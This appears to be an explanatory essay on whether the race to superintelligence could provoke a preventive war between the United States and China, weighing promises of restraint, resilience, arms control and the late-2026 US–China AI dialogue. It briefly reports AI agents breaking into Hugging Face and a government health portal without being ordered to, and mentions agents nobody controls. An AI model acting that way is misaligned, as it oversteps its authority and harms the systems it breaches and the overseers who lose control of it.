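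They see other ways in which AI could mislead governments. AI is harder to count than missiles, so two states could each believe they had the better chance of winning. A state might enter a confrontation without knowing that secret cyberattacks had compromised its forces. A weaker state that was falling further behind might also hand launch decisions to a machine. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. This might make the state's deterrent more likely to survive, but would also make accidental war more likely.

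The United States and China appear to see the AI race differently. President Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that most reports on Chinese official thinking find no fear of an approaching strategic defeat. He says Chinese experts regard the competition as gradual and care as much about putting AI to use as about having the best model. Rendall and his co-authors agree that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence.

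This is reassuring about an attack by China in the near future, but beliefs can change quickly. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's first premise in the case for deterrence is that China expects an American superintelligence to disempower it almost completely. Chinese leaders might come to expect this if they took American statements about winning literally. They might also treat a private company's success as the government's. According to research that Patell and Guest cite, Chinese military researchers made this connection after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human Go players.

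The change could also be too gradual to cause alarm. Another of Delaney's readers expects superintelligence to look mostly like a harmless commercial product, and its military uses to spread the way computers did. Governments would then never see an event as clear as a nuclear test.

The newsletter Import AI concludes from the RAND study that if war is more likely when leaders believe in powerful AI, experts who explain the technology to governments may increase the danger. Keeping leaders uninformed is hardly safer, since they might come to believe in powerful AI too suddenly to respond calmly. It would probably help to explain AI's limits as well as its power, including Fearon's reasons for thinking that a nuclear deterrent would survive.

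### What players do when they fall behind

Some researchers use role-play to study a contest for superintelligence, because nobody can observe a real one. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a game in which players act as governments and technology firms. The firms usually race each other, and they often neglect safety internally while telling governments that they take it seriously. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from "deploying radically transformative AI". The game's developers say this has worried them more over time.

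Analysts can use games like this to find moves they had overlooked and to see how players misread each other, but the games are poor evidence of how likely war is. If three sessions in ten ended with an attack, that would not mean a 30 per cent chance of a real one, because players lose nothing in a simulated war and know that the game will end that day. Players also usually learn from the rules that AI can transform the balance of power, whereas a real government would have to judge whether that was true from disputed intelligence.

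### A promise of restraint by the leading state

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller sorts the ways to avert an attack on AI development into three groups. A state can make the attack unlikely to succeed, threaten to retaliate, or make peace more attractive to the potential attacker. He thinks threats would work badly against cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination, because the victim may not know whom to punish.

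Patell and Guest explore how the United States could make peace more attractive by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it easily could. They call such a threat "trampling". The promise is meant to benefit the United States, because a preventive war with a near-equal would badly harm the country even if it probably won. As a precedent, they cite the Cold War, when the United States at times designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of for winning a war against the Soviet Union.

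The promise can work even if a rival does not fully believe it. The rival is in danger only if a decisive advantage is possible, the United States is on course to get one, and it would use that advantage to trample the rival. The rival may doubt each of these, and if it gives each a 0.7 chance, it puts the danger at 0.7³, or about 0.34. American reassurance that reduced only the last figure to 0.4 would lower the danger to about 0.2. If the rival expects to catch up eventually, the promise only has to hold until then.

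Two problems make the promise hard to believe. The first is that the power shift could weaken the penalties for breaking it. Normally, a government can make a promise more believable by making it publicly, because it would then suffer at home and abroad for breaking it. Political scientists call this "tying hands". But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the country gained from it, and other states could do little to punish a country with a decisive advantage. If AI brought enormous economic growth, forfeiting money pledged as a guarantee might also seem trivial.

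The second problem is that governments change. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the American government is restrained. An aggressive government would make a promise that required nothing of it as readily as a restrained one would, so the rival learns nothing from such a promise. If every restrained government but only half of aggressive ones would accept some burdensome safeguard, the rival's estimate rises to 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.15), or about 0.82, when the United States accepts it. Now suppose each of the next two presidential elections has a 0.2 chance of replacing a restrained government with an aggressive one, and no chance of the reverse. The chance that the government will be restrained after both elections is then about 0.53, lower than the rival's estimate before the safeguard. Patell and Guest add that the prospect of absolute power might change the aims of people already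 in office.

They therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make trampling difficult or impossible. One of their ideas is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules AI models are meant to follow. Delaney similarly suggests that a superintelligence might itself refuse to help its country disempower others. He also hopes that better lie detection could show whether leaders meant to keep their treaties, though this would be little help once those leaders had left office.

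A guarantee would solve the commitment problem only if the rival were sure that the United States could not retrain the model or keep another one without the rule. The rival would then no longer depend on American intentions. Patell and Guest accept that a credible promise is very hard to make if everyone is certain that the United States alone will gain overwhelming power, and they think it might then take technical breakthroughs and a great deal of policy work. So for now the available measures only ease the problem. A secure nuclear deterrent, which Fearon describes, may be the most dependable guarantee because a country that has one does not have to trust anyone's promise.

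### Mutual restraint and resilience

Mazarr, who opposes MAIM, proposes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress. They would also gather as much intelligence as possible on AI programmes and dangerous incidents. The United States would keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and would prepare its infrastructure and population for AI-related attacks and accidents. He calls this combination Resilient Equilibrium.

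The proposal depends on his view that superintelligence will emerge from "a thousand incremental steps" and progress unevenly across fields. People would still have to test discoveries and build factories, so no single moment would let one country dominate the rest. If he is right, there would be no sudden jump of the kind that leads to a late war in many models. But Krainin showed that a long, gradual shift can also lead to war. Gradual progress would help mainly by giving the two countries time to make concessions and copy each other.

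The pledge not to attack has a commitment problem of its own. A trailing state could sincerely promise in 2027 to leave American data centres alone and regret it in 2030 if it thought it was about to lose everything. Mazarr concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough. Some of his other measures may also conflict with each other. He wants the United States to hide and disperse parts of its AI industry, but he also wants states to know more about each other's progress. Investment that reassures Americans that they are not falling behind may look to China like an attempt to pull ahead.

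Frelinger and Mueller worry most about an all-out race driven by the belief that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their AGI Rideout strategy relies on resilience and draws on the developments that stabilised the superpowers' nuclear rivalry.

Resilience largely avoids the commitment problem by reducing what a state loses when a promise fails. In the row of the table where leaders are certain of domination and expect the attack to work, resilience that cut the loss from 100 to 50 would cut the loss averted from 80 to 40, and the state would no longer attack. But resilience mostly protects the country that builds it. American resilience would make the United States less inclined to attack China, and a Chinese attack less likely to work, but China would remain just as vulnerable to an American superintelligence. China would need similar defences,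 which might alarm the United States. Neither country could know beforehand whether its defences would hold against a superintelligent opponent.

Arms control could in principle protect both at once. In another essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why this is unusually difficult for AI. Civilian and military AI often work the same way and are closely mixed, so inspectors would have to look into each country's military and commercial secrets. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would keep military AI visibly distinct from civilian AI, for instance with special hardware or watermarks that others could verify. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep access to markets. The cartel could make military build-ups easier to see, but a state with a powerful civilian AI might still turn it to military use later.

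### What has come of the US–China dialogue

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in late September 2026 to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman welcomed the talks as an "important pathway" for governing AI, but said China wanted the United Nations to play the central role (Yeni Şafak, *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, suggested that the two sides could discuss AI agents that nobody controls and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

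An incident channel would need a lot of preparation. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy analyst Paul Triolo points out that each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and then agree with the other on which were serious enough to pass on. An obvious example is an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country without being ordered to. Agents built with OpenAI's models have already broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Australia says one breached a government health data portal. A warning through the channel could stop a government from mistaking such a break-in for sabotage it expected from a rival.

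Bessent was more specific on 10 November, as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

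Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told a broadcaster that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not launch major operations on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but the article mentions no military commitment. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would check it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

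The Chinese account also included promises of more cooperation on AI and of a plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. As of late November, neither government seems to have announced a formal session of the dialogue or a working incident channel. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

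Even if both governments carry out everything they have discussed, the talks will mainly reduce the risk of accidents and false alarms. Nothing made public so far would stop either country from using a decisive advantage, or let the other verify that it was not seeking one. Bessent still wants American laboratories to keep their lead, which he calls the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks China is still close enough to believe it can catch up. He says this makes cooperation harder. It also gives China a reason to keep competing instead of attacking. If new chip restrictions convinced Chinese leaders that they could no longer catch up, they would lose that reason while the two governments were still deciding which incidents to report.
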